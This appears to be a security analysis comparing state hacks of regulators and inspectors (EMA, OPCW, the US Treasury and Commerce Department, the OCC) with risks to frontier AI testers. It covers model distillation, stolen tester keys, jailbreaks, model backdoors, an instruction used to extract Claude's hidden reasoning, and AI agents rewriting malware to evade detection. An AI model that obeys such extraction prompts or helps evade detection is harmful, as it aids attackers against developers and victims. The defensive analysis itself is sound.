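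In 2016, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported 87 security weaknesses in seven computer systems at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator. The FDA didn't always protect the boundaries of its network, restrict users to the access their work required, or encrypt sensitive data. The auditors warned that these failings put companies' confidential information at risk.

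The audit shows that a large and experienced regulator can do a poor job of protecting other people's secrets. But the auditors didn't inspect any drug companies, whose networks might have had just as many weaknesses. Their report is also a decade old, so it is a poor guide to the FDA's defences today.

### Were the regulators easier targets?

The hackers who attacked EMA wanted vaccine documents, and they got Pfizer's and BioNTech's without breaking into either company. This doesn't establish that regulators are easier to break into than companies, or that the hackers chose EMA for that reason. They may never have tried the companies, or they may have tried and failed, and we can't tell which from BioNTech's statement.

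Hackers attacked vaccine developers in 2020. In July, Britain, the United States and Canada accused APT29, a group they tied to Russian intelligence, of trying to steal vaccine research from laboratories. According to Gazeta's *EUA, Reino Unido e Canadá acusam Rússia de tentar roubar dados*, the group used deceptive emails and malicious software, broadly the same methods the hackers reportedly used at EMA. In November, Microsoft said it had detected Russian and North Korean attempts to steal data from leading drug companies and vaccine researchers. Kemp and Hennop mention reports of attacks on Johnson & Johnson, Novavax, AstraZeneca and laboratories in South Korea and Spain.

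Attackers also targeted companies and agencies involved in distributing the vaccines. IBM found a series of attacks, possibly by states, on businesses in the supply chain and on the European Commission's department for taxation and customs. Attackers seem to have pursued almost every kind of organisation that might know something useful about the vaccines, including regulators.

To tell which kind of target was easiest to break into, we would need to know how often hackers tried each kind and how often they succeeded. Suppose they attacked 20 companies and got into five, and attacked four regulators and got into one. Their success rate would be a quarter for both, even though a newspaper reader might remember only the regulator. Nobody has published the real figures. Most failed attempts never become public, and some victims don't realise they have lost anything. EMA had to tell the companies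 whose documents the hackers had accessed, whereas a company that loses its own trade secrets may have less reason to announce it.

There is better evidence of a rise in cyber incidents at European public bodies. The European Court of Auditors, which checks the EU's spending, reported in 2022 that significant incidents at EU institutions and agencies had increased more than tenfold between 2018 and 2021. At least 22 of these bodies had suffered one within two years, and the auditors gave the attack on EMA as an example. The increase may reflect more attacks, better detection or weak defences, and the count doesn't cover drug companies.

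Britain's regulator must have held much of the same information as EMA, because it had approved the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December 2020, a week before EMA announced the attack. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said at the time that there was no evidence that the attack had affected the British regulator. This was an early assessment of a single incident, but it is a reason not to assume that all regulators shared EMA's weaknesses.

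The EMA case shows that a company's defences protect only the copies of documents it keeps itself. Once Pfizer and BioNTech had submitted their documents, the security of those copies depended on EMA's passwords, its email and the way it set up new accounts, which the companies didn't control. Submitting them would have added risk even if EMA had been better defended than either company, because every extra copy gives a thief another place to try.

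A regulator can also be worth attacking even when it is harder to break into than the companies it regulates. The hackers who broke into EMA got documents from two competing vaccine projects and the private opinions of the officials judging them. The hackers would have had to break into at least two companies to get those documents elsewhere, and they still wouldn't have had the officials' emails.

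## Have state hackers attacked other inspectors and regulators?

Hackers have attacked several supervisory bodies besides medicines regulators. Western governments accuse Russian military intelligence of trying to break into the world's chemical weapons inspectorate. The US government blames hackers linked to China for intrusions at its Treasury and Commerce departments. Hackers also read a US bank regulator's email for more than a year, but nobody had publicly identified them when the breach was disclosed.

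### Russian officers in a hotel car park

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, oversees the treaty that bans chemical weapons. Governments declare their stockpiles and certain chemical plants to it, and its staff inspect them. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2018) lists 241 industrial inspections planned for that year. Outside laboratories, including the Spiez Laboratory in Switzerland, analyse samples for the OPCW.

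In the spring of 2018, some of this work concerned Russia directly. Someone had poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, with a nerve agent in Salisbury, England. According to the UK Government's *Minister for Europe statement*, the OPCW was checking Britain's identification of the poison and was also due to analyse a chemical attack in Douma, Syria.

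That April, four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, flew to the Netherlands on diplomatic passports. ASDNews' *Netherlands Defence Intelligence and Security Service disrupts Russian cyber operation targeting OPCW* (2018), a reprint of the Dutch defence ministry's announcement, describes the operation. The men hired a car and parked it at the Marriott hotel beside the OPCW's offices. In the boot they had equipment for breaking into Wi-Fi networks, with its antenna hidden under a jacket on the rear shelf. The equipment was running on 13 April when Dutch military intelligence, which had been watching the men, stopped the operation and escorted them out of the country.

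The trip seems to have been a fallback. PoliticsHome reported that the GRU had first tried to hack the OPCW from Moscow and sent the team when that failed. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian GRU Officers with International Hacking* describes this as the GRU's usual routine. Officers in Russia researched their victims and sent them deceptive emails. If they didn't capture a password, or the password didn't open the right files, colleagues travelled to the victim, broke in through nearby Wi-Fi and passed the access back to the officers in Russia.

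In May, after the Dutch had expelled the four men, GRU hackers emailed OPCW employees while posing as Swiss federal authorities, according to the UK Government.

The OPCW found no evidence that the operation in The Hague had compromised any information. It had separately noticed other attempts to break into its systems with malware, and it proposed a special fund for security tools.

American prosecutors say the four officers planned to travel on to Spiez, Switzerland, where a laboratory was analysing military chemical agents, including the one used in Salisbury. The laboratory's spokesman told NPR that unknown hackers had probed its computers in recent months but stolen no data, according to KPBS (2018). He would not tell the Associated Press whether the laboratory had handled samples from the Skripal case, because its contract with the OPCW required confidentiality, iNFOnews reported.

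In the summer of 2018, other attackers exploited the laboratory's reputation. They copied an invitation to an international conference that the laboratory had published online, added malicious software and sent it to people elsewhere. MELANI, the Swiss government's cyber reporting centre, describes the campaign in *Whoever uses the same password more than once, helps attackers* (2018) and notes that the attackers did not attack the laboratory itself.

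The laboratory's findings may have reached Moscow anyway. On 14 April, the day after the Dutch stopped the operation, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said he had obtained the confidential Spiez report "from a confidential source", according to the personal blog blog.cyberwar.nl. The blog's author did not know how Lavrov got it, and someone could have passed it to him without any hacking.

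The evidence that Russia was responsible is unusually strong because Dutch intelligence caught the men with their equipment. The United States later charged them, though the charges remain accusations, and the Council of the European Union (2020) imposed sanctions over the attempt. Moscow called the claims "another orchestrated act of propaganda", according to *Russian cyber attacks are actions of ‘pariah state’, says UK* in The Irish Times.

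The motive is less certain. Dawn's *Dutch 'thwart Russian cyber attack on chemical weapons watchdog'* reports that British diplomats thought the timing was unlikely to be a coincidence, while Dutch officials said it was unclear whether the operation was linked to the Skripal case. British officials suggested to PoliticsHome that the GRU may have wanted to discredit the investigation, as it had done elsewhere.

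After investigators exposed Russia's state doping programme, the GRU broke into several anti-doping bodies, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. In September 2016, two GRU officers who were later caught in The Hague went to Lausanne, where the World Anti-Doping Agency was holding a conference. They compromised a hotel's Wi-Fi and then the laptop of a Canadian anti-doping official staying there. Their colleagues used the official's stolen passwords to enter the Canadian agency's network.

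The GRU then published private or medical information on some 250 athletes under the name of a fake activist group, and contacted about 186 reporters to publicise it. It had altered some of the documents. The hackers who attacked EMA reportedly altered the agency's correspondence too.

### A supplier's key to the US Treasury

In 2024 hackers got into several workstations at the US Treasury, according to Michigan Public (2024). They had stolen a key that BeyondTrust, an American software company, used to secure a service that lets technicians operate an employee's computer remotely. The key let them get around the service's protections. The Treasury learned of the breach from BeyondTrust on 8 December.

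In a letter to Congress three weeks later, the department attributed the attack to a hacking group sponsored by the Chinese state, Fortune (2024) reported. The attribution is official, but the letter gave only "available indicators" as its basis.

The public knows less about what the hackers were looking for. The Washington Post reported that they had breached the Treasury Secretary's office and the office that administers economic sanctions. CNN reported that they had also breached the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), according to SecurityWeek, but CNN relied on three unnamed officials.

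CFIUS is the part of this case that most resembles AI testing. The Treasury Secretary chairs it, and more than a dozen other agencies take part. It reviews foreign takeovers, investments in start-ups and property deals near military bases for national security risks, according to SiliconANGLE's *Chinese hackers breached US government office that reviews foreign investments* (2025). To judge a deal, the committee needs to know what a company makes and who would control it, so its files probably contain commercial secrets and the government's concerns about the buyer.

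The Treasury did not initially disclose which documents the hackers had obtained or how many computers they had entered. A student blog at the University of Calgary reports that they accessed more than 400 computers and 3,000 unclassified files, including material on sanctions and foreign investment. A student blog is a weak source, but if its figures are right, the breach was much larger than the first reports of "several" workstations suggested.

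The hackers may have been after the Treasury's sanctions plans rather than companies' secrets. A government under American sanctions, or worried about them, would want to know whom the Treasury planned to sanction next, and it couldn't have learned that from any company. The same hackers got into law firms and non-governmental organisations through BeyondTrust, according to Fortune (2025). Law firms often prepare their clients' CFIUS filings, so a spy could find some of the same papers there.

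### The Commerce Secretary's email

In 2023, hackers read the email of Gina Raimondo, then head of the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI. The most detailed account is *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and outside experts that investigated major cyber incidents for the US government.

When someone logs in to Microsoft's online email, Microsoft's identity system issues a token, a small piece of data that proves who the user is. Microsoft signs the token with a secret cryptographic key. The mail server checks the signature and opens the mailbox without asking for the password again. Anyone with the signing key can therefore make tokens for other people's accounts.

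A group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 had obtained a 2016 signing key that Microsoft had meant to retire in March 2021 but hadn't. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but because of a flaw in how Microsoft's software checked signatures, it also opened business and government mailboxes. With the key and the flaw, the hackers could get into almost any account on the service, including Raimondo's, however strong its password.

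The Board describes Storm-0558 as a group affiliated with China that was seeking intelligence. The hackers entered mailboxes at 22 organisations and downloaded about 60,000 emails from one of them, the State Department. The Board gives no comparable figure for emails from the Commerce Department, which decides which sensitive technologies American companies may export. Its officials' email could well contain companies' confidential information, but whether the hackers found any is not public.

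The hackers can't have taken any AI test results, because the department had not yet set up its AI institute. The case is also weak evidence of how well CAISI protects itself today, because the Board blamed "a cascade of security failures at Microsoft", and any developer using the same email service would have been exposed in the same way.

The State Department discovered the intrusion because it had paid Microsoft for more detailed logs and had written a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", to flag unusual access to mailboxes. The Commerce Department learned of its breach from Microsoft a week later.

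The Board's review also gives a clearer example of a small organisation exposing a large one. Microsoft bought Affirmed Networks in 2020, and believes that Storm-0558 had already compromised the device of an engineer there. After the purchase, Microsoft gave the engineer a login to its corporate network, and in 2021 the hackers used the compromised device to get in. Microsoft suspects that this intrusion is connected to the theft of the signing key but has produced no specific evidence. According to Microsoft, the hackers had picked the engineer for expertise in 5G and advanced networking, so they may not have been looking for a way into Microsoft.

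### The bank regulator's inbox

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises more than 1,000 American financial institutions. From June 2023, hackers had access to more than 100 of its email accounts and about 150,000 messages, according to Finextra. Microsoft discovered the breach in February 2025, according to Mortgage Professional America's *Major banks restrict data sharing after OCC cyber breach*.

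The OCC said the emails included "highly sensitive information" about banks' financial condition, which it used in its inspections. GRC Report's *OCC Email Breach Prompts JPMorgan & BNY Mellon to Curb Data Sharing* adds that the hackers may also have seen classified National Security Letters, which the FBI uses to demand customer records, and reports on banks' cybersecurity. The cybersecurity reports would be the most useful of these to anyone planning to break into a bank, and banks feared that the hackers would use the stolen material for further attacks or extortion.

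The hackers had not been identified when the banks reacted in April 2025, according to Fast Company's *Major U.S. banks pause data sharing with this federal bureau*. They had secretly read email for well over a year, which looks more like espionage than ordinary crime but is weak evidence that a state was responsible.

The OCC hack is the only one of the four cases in which supervised companies are known to have changed what they shared. JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon (BNY) stopped sending information to the OCC electronically, according to Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan, BNY Limit Information Sharing With OCC After Hack* (2025). Banking Dive cites a Wall Street Journal report that Bank of America had also paused sharing, but Fast Company reported that it was moving to more secure electronic channels. Citi changed nothing because it had not been emailing such material.

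Some banks reportedly learned the full extent of the breach only shortly before they acted. The OCC later reorganised and raised the status of its technology and security department from June 2025, according to Brandt in *Banks Pull Back After OCC Hack, Now the Regulator Is Rethinking Security*.

| | OPCW, 2018 | US Treasury, 2024 | US Commerce Department, 2023 | OCC, 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
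| **Attacker** | Russian military intelligence | Group sponsored by the Chinese state | Storm-0558, a group linked to China | Unknown in April 2025 |
| **Strength of attribution** | Very strong: officers caught with equipment | Official, with little public evidence | Strong: official review with technical evidence | None |
| **Route in** | Deceptive emails, then Wi-Fi from a parked car | Key stolen from a software supplier | Forged tokens, signed with a stolen Microsoft key | Email system |
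| **Held for others** | Governments' declarations, inspection results, laboratory findings | Details of foreign investments, if the reports about CFIUS are right | Probably some company information | Banks' financial condition, possibly their cybersecurity |
| **Taken** | Nothing, according to the OPCW | Unclassified documents | Contents of the Secretary's mailboxes; volume not public | Access to about 150,000 emails |
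| **Reaction of those supervised** | No known cut in sharing | No known cut in sharing | No known cut in sharing | Several banks restricted electronic sharing |

### How closely do AI testers resemble these bodies?

The hackers who attacked EMA, the OCC and the Commerce Department all read email. AI testers probably use email to discuss unreleased models, circulate draft findings and receive documents from developers, and testing a model through an API doesn't protect those emails.

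Inspectors also correspond with many people. The OPCW has 193 member states, and CFIUS draws on more than a dozen agencies, about as many as are in CAISI's taskforce on national security risks. The false Spiez invitation shows how attackers can exploit such relationships without breaking into the inspector's own systems. AI testers have fewer correspondents than the OPCW, but some of those correspondents work at the companies that build frontier models. Testers also travel to conferences, and the Canadian anti-doping official's hacked laptop shows the risk of working on hotel Wi-Fi.

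Hackers can use a deadline to decide when to attack. The GRU arrived in The Hague while the OPCW was working on the Skripal case, and the documents leaked from EMA dated from a few weeks before its decision on the first vaccine. An AI company's release dates are harder to predict, but a spy who hears that a launch is near can guess that testers have the model. Busy staff might also take shortcuts with security to meet a deadline, though there is no evidence that this caused any of these breaches.

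The OPCW and the anti-doping agencies were investigating accusations against Russia, which gave Russia a reason to discredit them as well as spy on them. CAISI is in a similar position with China when it assesses Chinese models and looks for backdoors in them. When AISI tests an American model for hacking skills, it isn't accusing a foreign government, so a spy might still want the results but would have less reason to forge or leak them.

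EMA and CFIUS differ most from AI testers in what they store. Both need their own copies of companies' files, so a hacker who broke into EMA could steal a company's submission. Breaking into an AI tester will usually give a hacker a way to query the model, but not a copy of it.

The developer can also withdraw that access by cancelling the tester's API key, but this wouldn't recover test results and documents that a thief had already copied. In the Commerce case, Storm-0558 lost access to the mailboxes once Microsoft cancelled the stolen signing key, and almost immediately began sending deceptive emails to try to get back in. But it still had the 60,000 emails it had downloaded from the State Department.

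Cancelling a stolen key only helps if someone notices the theft in time. Storm-0558 had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks, and the OCC's hackers had access for far longer. A test of an AI model may be over before anyone notices, and a thief who stayed inside the tester's network could wait for the next key.

Pfizer and the other companies whose documents were stolen from EMA couldn't monitor EMA's servers. An AI developer that runs the model itself can record every question sent with a tester's key, so it may be able to spot a thief before the tester does. It still can't see what happens to the tester's email or stored results.

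AI testers may also have more to lose from a breach. The OCC has legal authority over banks, and the reports describe the banks changing how they sent information rather than refusing supervision. A developer that lost confidence in AISI or CAISI could stop sharing information altogether. Citi's response suggests that a developer might not need to stop if it had already kept its most sensitive material out of email.

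These cases only weakly support the idea that hackers attack inspectors because the companies they inspect are better defended. The GRU seems to have cared about the OPCW's own findings, which it could not have got from a chemicals company. The hackers in the Treasury and Commerce cases had good reason to want the US government's plans. The OCC breach fits the idea best, since much of the stolen material was about banks, but we don't know who the hackers were, so we can't say why they chose the OCC.

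In both cases blamed on China, the hackers got in with a key belonging to a supplier, which in the Commerce case was Microsoft. An assessment of an AI tester's security therefore has to cover the companies that provide its email, cloud computing and technical support, as well as its own staff and systems. Developers have suppliers too, sometimes the same ones, so this doesn't by itself make testers easier to attack than them.

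### The breaches nobody hears about

As with the medicines regulators, these cases can't show how often hackers attack inspectors compared with companies, partly because some kinds of victim are much more likely to disclose attacks. Government bodies often have to disclose breaches. The Treasury, for example, reported its breach to Congress, and journalists soon had the letter. Companies may disclose less. In the Operation Aurora campaign, hackers from China attacked Google and more than two dozen other companies to steal trade secrets. Only Google publicly confirmed that it was a victim, according to a Council on Foreign Relations summary that the Cyber Safety Review Board cites.

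Suppose hackers break into ten regulators and ten companies, and eight of the regulators disclose it but only two of the companies do. The public would hear of four times as many breaches at regulators as at companies, even though the actual numbers were equal. The real disclosure rates are unknown, so we can't correct for the difference.

Many attacks on inspectors must also go unreported. The Dutch defence ministry said that intelligence services' findings rarely become public, and that the government had deliberately made an exception for the OPCW operation to hamper the officers involved. Without that exception, the best-documented attack on an inspectorate might not be publicly known.

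Other breaches stay secret because the victim never discovers them. Outsiders uncovered all four attacks described here: Dutch intelligence, BeyondTrust, the State Department with Microsoft, and Microsoft again at the OCC. The start date of the Commerce intrusion is uncertain because Microsoft dated it from logs that normally went back only 30 days. A US government department missed an intruder in its Secretary's email, so a small AI tester could presumably miss one too. The lack of a known breach at a tester would therefore be only weak evidence that nobody had got in.

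The hackers in these cases also attacked companies that had what they wanted. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, one of the GRU officers charged over the anti-doping attacks began researching the networks and staff of Westinghouse, an American nuclear power company, in 2014, and the GRU then sent Westinghouse employees deceptive emails to steal their passwords. Google has connected Storm-0558 to the group behind Operation Aurora, a hacking campaign against companies.

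## What could an attacker achieve by breaking into a tester?

State hackers who break into a tester might use an unreleased model, try to copy it, find out what a rival can do, or falsify or discredit the test results. In May 2026 the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, published a report on the risks of giving outsiders access to closed models. The report covers most of these aims, though often with little evidence.

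### How RUSI mapped the risks

Hurel and colleagues based their report mainly on three online workshops between October and December 2025 and on conversations with individual experts. They consulted 39 experts in total.

Google sponsored the work behind RUSI's *Secure Access to Frontier AI Taskforce*. According to the report, participants included staff of Google, Google DeepMind, METR and Irregular, so both developers and testers had a say. Google has a commercial reason to stress the dangers of sharing its models, but the report's first recommendation is that security concerns should not get in the way of testing, which a company trying to keep testers out would be unlikely to want.

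A bigger problem is the lack of evidence. The report calls some of its threats hypothetical, and many of its examples come from outside AI testing. Its example of stolen credentials involves hackers who took login tokens from a sales chatbot and used them to copy companies' customer data. In an example closer to testing, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in 2023, and the full model, including the weights, ended up on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network.

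The report covers access by private testers and independent researchers, but not by government regulators or law enforcement. AISI and CAISI are neither regulators nor private, so the report's ratings don't strictly apply to them.

Hurel and colleagues sort the risks into seven categories:

- **Model theft:** an attacker gets a working copy of the model, either by taking the weights or by distillation, which means training another model on its answers.
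- **Capability reconstruction:** an attacker learns enough about how the developer built the model to build a similar one.
- **Model manipulation:** an attacker changes the model itself, for example by adding a backdoor.
- **Jailbreak or safety bypass:** an attacker gets past the safeguards without changing the model.
- **Accidental exposure:** someone reveals sensitive material by mistake.
- **Credential compromise:** an attacker uses a tester's stolen login.
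- **Access persistence:** a login keeps working after the test has ended, and an attacker exploits it.

They treat "weaponisation", the use of a model to cause real harm, as a possible outcome of the other seven. The categories overlap. For example, a thief who uses a stolen login for distillation commits both credential compromise and model theft.

### What the ratings say about testers

The report's Access–Risk Matrix rates how much each type of access contributes to each risk. "High" means the attack would be much harder without that access, "medium" means the access makes the attack meaningfully easier, and "low" means it contributes little or only indirectly. The matrix treats some combinations as not applicable and gives them no rating.

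| Type of access | Rated high for | Rated low for |
|---|---|---|
| Sending requests and reading answers | Jailbreaks | Capability reconstruction, accidental exposure |
| Reading the model's internals | Model theft, accidental exposure | None |
| Changing the model's internals | Manipulation, jailbreaks, weaponisation, access persistence | None |
| System prompt and settings | None | Manipulation |
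| Training data | Capability reconstruction, accidental exposure | Jailbreaks |
| Test data and results | Accidental exposure | Manipulation, weaponisation |
| Connected tools and systems | Access persistence | None |
| Computers that run the model | Credential compromise, access persistence | Capability reconstruction, jailbreaks |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that the ability to change a model's internals is the most dangerous type of access. They rate requests and test results, which are what most testers have, as the least dangerous overall. The low rating means only that this type of access wouldn't help an attacker much. An attack could still be likely or do serious damage.

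The matrix also has no row for a model with its safeguards off. It rates ordinary requests as high for jailbreaks, because an attacker can use them to look for gaps in the safeguards. An attacker who steals a tester's login to a helpful-only model has no refusal training to get past, so the medium rating for weaponisation looks too low in that case.

The matrix also lists credential compromise as not applicable to connected tools and systems, which is odd because the report includes API credentials in that type of access and another of its tables links the two. This may be an oversight. Hurel and colleagues describe their ratings as indicative and expect to revise them.

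### Using a model before its release

A hacker who wants to use an unreleased model needs a working login, which might be on a tester's computer or in an email. The model's answers could be valuable. Mozilla's chief technology officer said that Anthropic's Mythos had found 271 vulnerabilities in the latest build of Firefox (TechRadar, *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We're investigating'*). A US official said that Mythos had also found flaws in classified government systems during an authorised test (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*).

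Criminals already use stolen AI keys. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes suspected members of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands money not to publish it. They stole a victim's AI keys and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A developer may watch a tester's key more closely than that one, which belonged to an ordinary customer.

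Fear of discovery can also limit what a thief does with a model. According to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, outsiders who got into Mythos through a contractor's access in April 2026 asked it only for simple tasks, such as creating websites, so that Anthropic wouldn't notice them. A spy who had to be that careful would get little out of a hacking model, though hacking requests would stand out somewhat less among a tester's usual queries.

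Russia probably has the clearest use for such access. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group that used Claude at every stage of its operations, from choosing targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When a security product detected the group's malware, AI agents rewrote it until it was no longer detected. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic says the evidence fits public reports linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, also known as APT29, which was accused of trying to steal vaccine research in 2020.

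The same hackers broke into at least three companies that run hotels' guest Wi-Fi to reach officials and drone manufacturers who stayed there. A service willing to take such an indirect route might well consider breaking into an AI tester. However, the group managed with models that anyone can buy. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Mythos or Fable, its most capable models, so it's not clear that the Russians felt they needed a better one.

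There is some evidence of Chinese interest too. According to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), the Chinese AI company Zhipu first tried to extract the hacking abilities of Fable, then turned to an older model when Fable's defences proved too hard to get past. A tester's login with the safeguards off could have removed that obstacle. Zhipu isn't a state hacking group, though, and it wanted to train its own model rather than break into anyone's network. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* reports that Chinese military researchers used Claude to write 16 tools for suppressing air defences, aimed at Taiwan. This is closer to state use, but the work didn't require an unreleased model.

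The argument is mostly inference for North Korea and Iran. Neither country has a company building models near the frontier, so they would struggle to use a rival's training methods. A few weeks with a strong hacking model could be more useful to them. Anthropic argues that AI has largely closed the gap in labour and tools between well-resourced states and individual hackers. If so, brief access would help a small intelligence service more than a large one. This gives both countries a motive, but isn't evidence that either has tried.

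### Copying the model

A hacker could copy a model by stealing its weights, but testers aren't known to hold the weights of closed models. A hacker could also use a tester's login to distill the model, which means training another model on its answers, but this takes a very large number of questions and answers.

Suppose a stolen key allows 10 million tokens (words or parts of words) a day for 30 days. That is 300 million tokens, or about 225 million English words, enough for more than 2,000 long novels. The daily allowance is an assumption, since testers' real limits aren't public.

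The first distillation campaigns that Anthropic made public were far larger. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of generating over 16 million exchanges (a request and its answer) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimates that the two larger campaigns, by Moonshot and MiniMax, totaled 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. The table applies the same assumption to the other figures.

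| | Exchanges | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen tester key, 30 days (assumed) | 12,000–30,000 | 300 million |
| DeepSeek, disclosed February 2026 | Over 150,000 | 1.5–3.8 billion |
| Moonshot, disclosed February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | 34–85 billion |
| MiniMax, disclosed February 2026 | Over 13 million | 130–325 billion |
| Alibaba, May–July 2026 | Over 151 million | 1.5–3.8 trillion |

The stolen key would yield between 0.08% and 0.2% as many tokens as Moonshot and MiniMax obtained together. At 10 million tokens a day, a thief would need at least 41 years to match their total. DeepSeek's campaign was at least five times larger than anything the key allows, and even that would have had a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model, according to Interconnects.

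The key's output looks even smaller next to later campaigns. Alibaba's traffic peaked at almost three million exchanges a day, according to Infobae. At that rate, Alibaba would have matched the key's entire monthly output in less than 15 minutes, if the exchanges were of similar length.

An attacker who stole the weights would have the whole model for good. A model with a trillion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights) occupies about one terabyte if each parameter takes up one byte, and copying it over a connection of one gigabit per second would take a little over two hours. The key's 300 million tokens would come to only about 1.2 gigabytes of text, and even a full terabyte of such text would contain none of the weights.

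With 300 million tokens, a thief could run one hacking operation a day for a month if each took 10 million tokens. Real operations may need much more or much less, but even a handful of successful break-ins could justify stealing the key. The key is therefore much more useful for briefly using an unguarded model than for copying it.

But a tester's tokens might be worth more than ordinary ones. Distillers especially want the model's hidden reasoning. Alibaba added an instruction to each request to make Claude reveal its reasoning, and Moonshot found another way around the protections. A tester may be able to read this reasoning directly, and from an unreleased model.

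AI researcher natolambert, who writes Interconnects, explains in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that data without this reasoning would be very hard to train on. He thinks distillation is most useful when a company is moving into a new subject, so a few thousand well-chosen answers about hacking might help a company get started. But he puts a typical dataset for this stage of training at around a million prompts, and a lot of work remains after that. The most capable model is also often not the best one to distill from.

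Even a key with ten times the daily allowance would give the copier at most 2% of Interconnects' lower estimate for the February campaigns. A tester's stored transcripts could be a better source, because they may contain months of answers from several models, and a thief could copy them without a key. The number of transcripts testers keep isn't public.

Copying suits China better than any other state. By September 2026 Anthropic had accused seven Chinese companies of distilling its models. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. American prosecutors have charged a former Google employee with economic espionage over secrets about the company's AI computing systems. Hurel and colleagues cite the case as an example of capability reconstruction.

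It is less clear whether the Chinese state directed the distillation. According to Kundu's *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities*, Anthropic told two senators in a June letter that the Chinese government was complicit in Alibaba's campaign. Anthropic competes with Alibaba, and Kundu's account of the letter gives no evidence for the accusation. The companies also have commercial reasons of their own to copy Claude.

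The distillers didn't need to hack a tester either. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that all seven campaigns targeted models on general sale rather than Mythos. SenseTime allegedly bought transcripts of Claude's answers from data vendors, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*. Anthropic says educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups were the most common routes for setting up fraudulent accounts. Pretending to be a security researcher is presumably much easier than breaking into a real one's network, and a distiller can do it thousands of times.

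### Finding out what a rival can do

A spy who only wants to know how capable a model is could learn enough from draft findings in a tester's email or shared files. Copying them doesn't require access to the model, so it leaves no unusual queries for the developer to notice.

Hurel and colleagues note that test results show what a model can do and where its developer is heading. They rate this information as a medium contribution to capability reconstruction, but it would also help a government that only wanted time to prepare its own networks.

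A rival company could also use advance notice of a new model. When Anthropic released one during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A tester's results would have let it prepare questions about the model's strongest abilities before the release. The gain would probably have been small, since MiniMax reacted within a day anyway.

Some results are valuable because of what the model was testing. If Mythos did find flaws in classified American systems, a foreign intelligence service would badly want a list of them. The list might be more useful to it than access to Mythos, because it would cover exactly the systems the service wants to enter.

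This aim suits China and Russia about equally well. Hackers linked to China have already read the Commerce Secretary's email and broken into Treasury computers, and CAISI's assessments of Chinese models give Beijing a direct interest in its files. The Russian group in Anthropic's report copied whole mailboxes and targeted ministries, embassies, think tanks and people connected with American foreign policy. An AI institute would fit easily among those targets. Neither country would have to do anything new, whereas copying a model through a tester would be an unusual and inefficient use of a break-in.

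### Falsifying or discrediting the results

Hackers could secretly change a tester's results before anyone acts on them, or publish stolen material to make people doubt the tester. RUSI's seven categories cover neither attack. Its "model manipulation" category is about altering the model rather than the tester's findings.

Changes to a tester's results would be difficult to hide. The hacker would have to alter the scores, the transcripts behind them and any copies that colleagues had already received. The developer has its own test results and, if the model ran on its servers, its own record of the session. Other testers may have run similar tests. If a model scored far better or worse than expected, someone would probably notice and run the test again.

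A false alarm could still be useful to an attacker. A foreign government that wanted to delay an American model could have hackers make it look more dangerous than it was, and the developer might hold back the release while everyone checked. Making a dangerous model look safe would be harder to exploit, because the attacker would have to benefit more from the model's release than from the secret itself.

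If a tester's account has permission to retrain a model, hackers who break into the account could try to alter the model. Hurel and colleagues rate this as a high risk for manipulation. But developers normally keep a customer's retrained version separate from the original, so the changes would distort the test without reaching the public.

Discrediting a tester is much easier, because hackers only need to publish selected emails with a few changes, as happened to EMA. Emails in which researchers doubted their own test, or a minister pressed them to finish it, could be damaging even if the final result was sound. The tester would then have to explain which parts were false, possibly by releasing more confidential material.

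Russia has the strongest record of leaking stolen information to discredit a tester, if American prosecutors are right about the anti-doping attacks. China might want to discredit CAISI's criticism of Chinese models, but the hackers in the Treasury and Commerce cases took information without publishing it.

A Russian service could use even a test of an American model to stir up distrust of Western governments. A few embarrassing emails stolen from the tester would be enough, whether or not it also held model weights, keys or details of software flaws.

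## Has an AI tester been attacked or breached yet?

As of autumn 2026, no government, developer or tester appears to have publicly confirmed that state hackers broke into AISI, CAISI, METR, Apollo Research or Irregular. A minor or foreign-language report could have gone largely unnoticed, but AI testing has no well-known equivalent of the EMA hack. The nearest cases are deceptive emails to AI researchers and policy experts, leaks through people authorized to use a model, and tests in which the model attacked outsiders.

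In a report on late 2025, Google said it had not observed government-backed hackers directly attacking frontier models or generative AI products. It had seen frequent attempts to copy models by querying them, but those came from companies and researchers. Google presumably sees much less of what happens inside a tester's network than it does of activity on its own products. The report also covers a period before Mythos and the other strong hacking models of 2026, which gave spies more reason to be interested.

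### How much does the silence tell us?

Only a handful of organisations test frontier models before release, and most started no more than about three years ago. Even if state hackers broke into them fairly often, there would be few cases to report.

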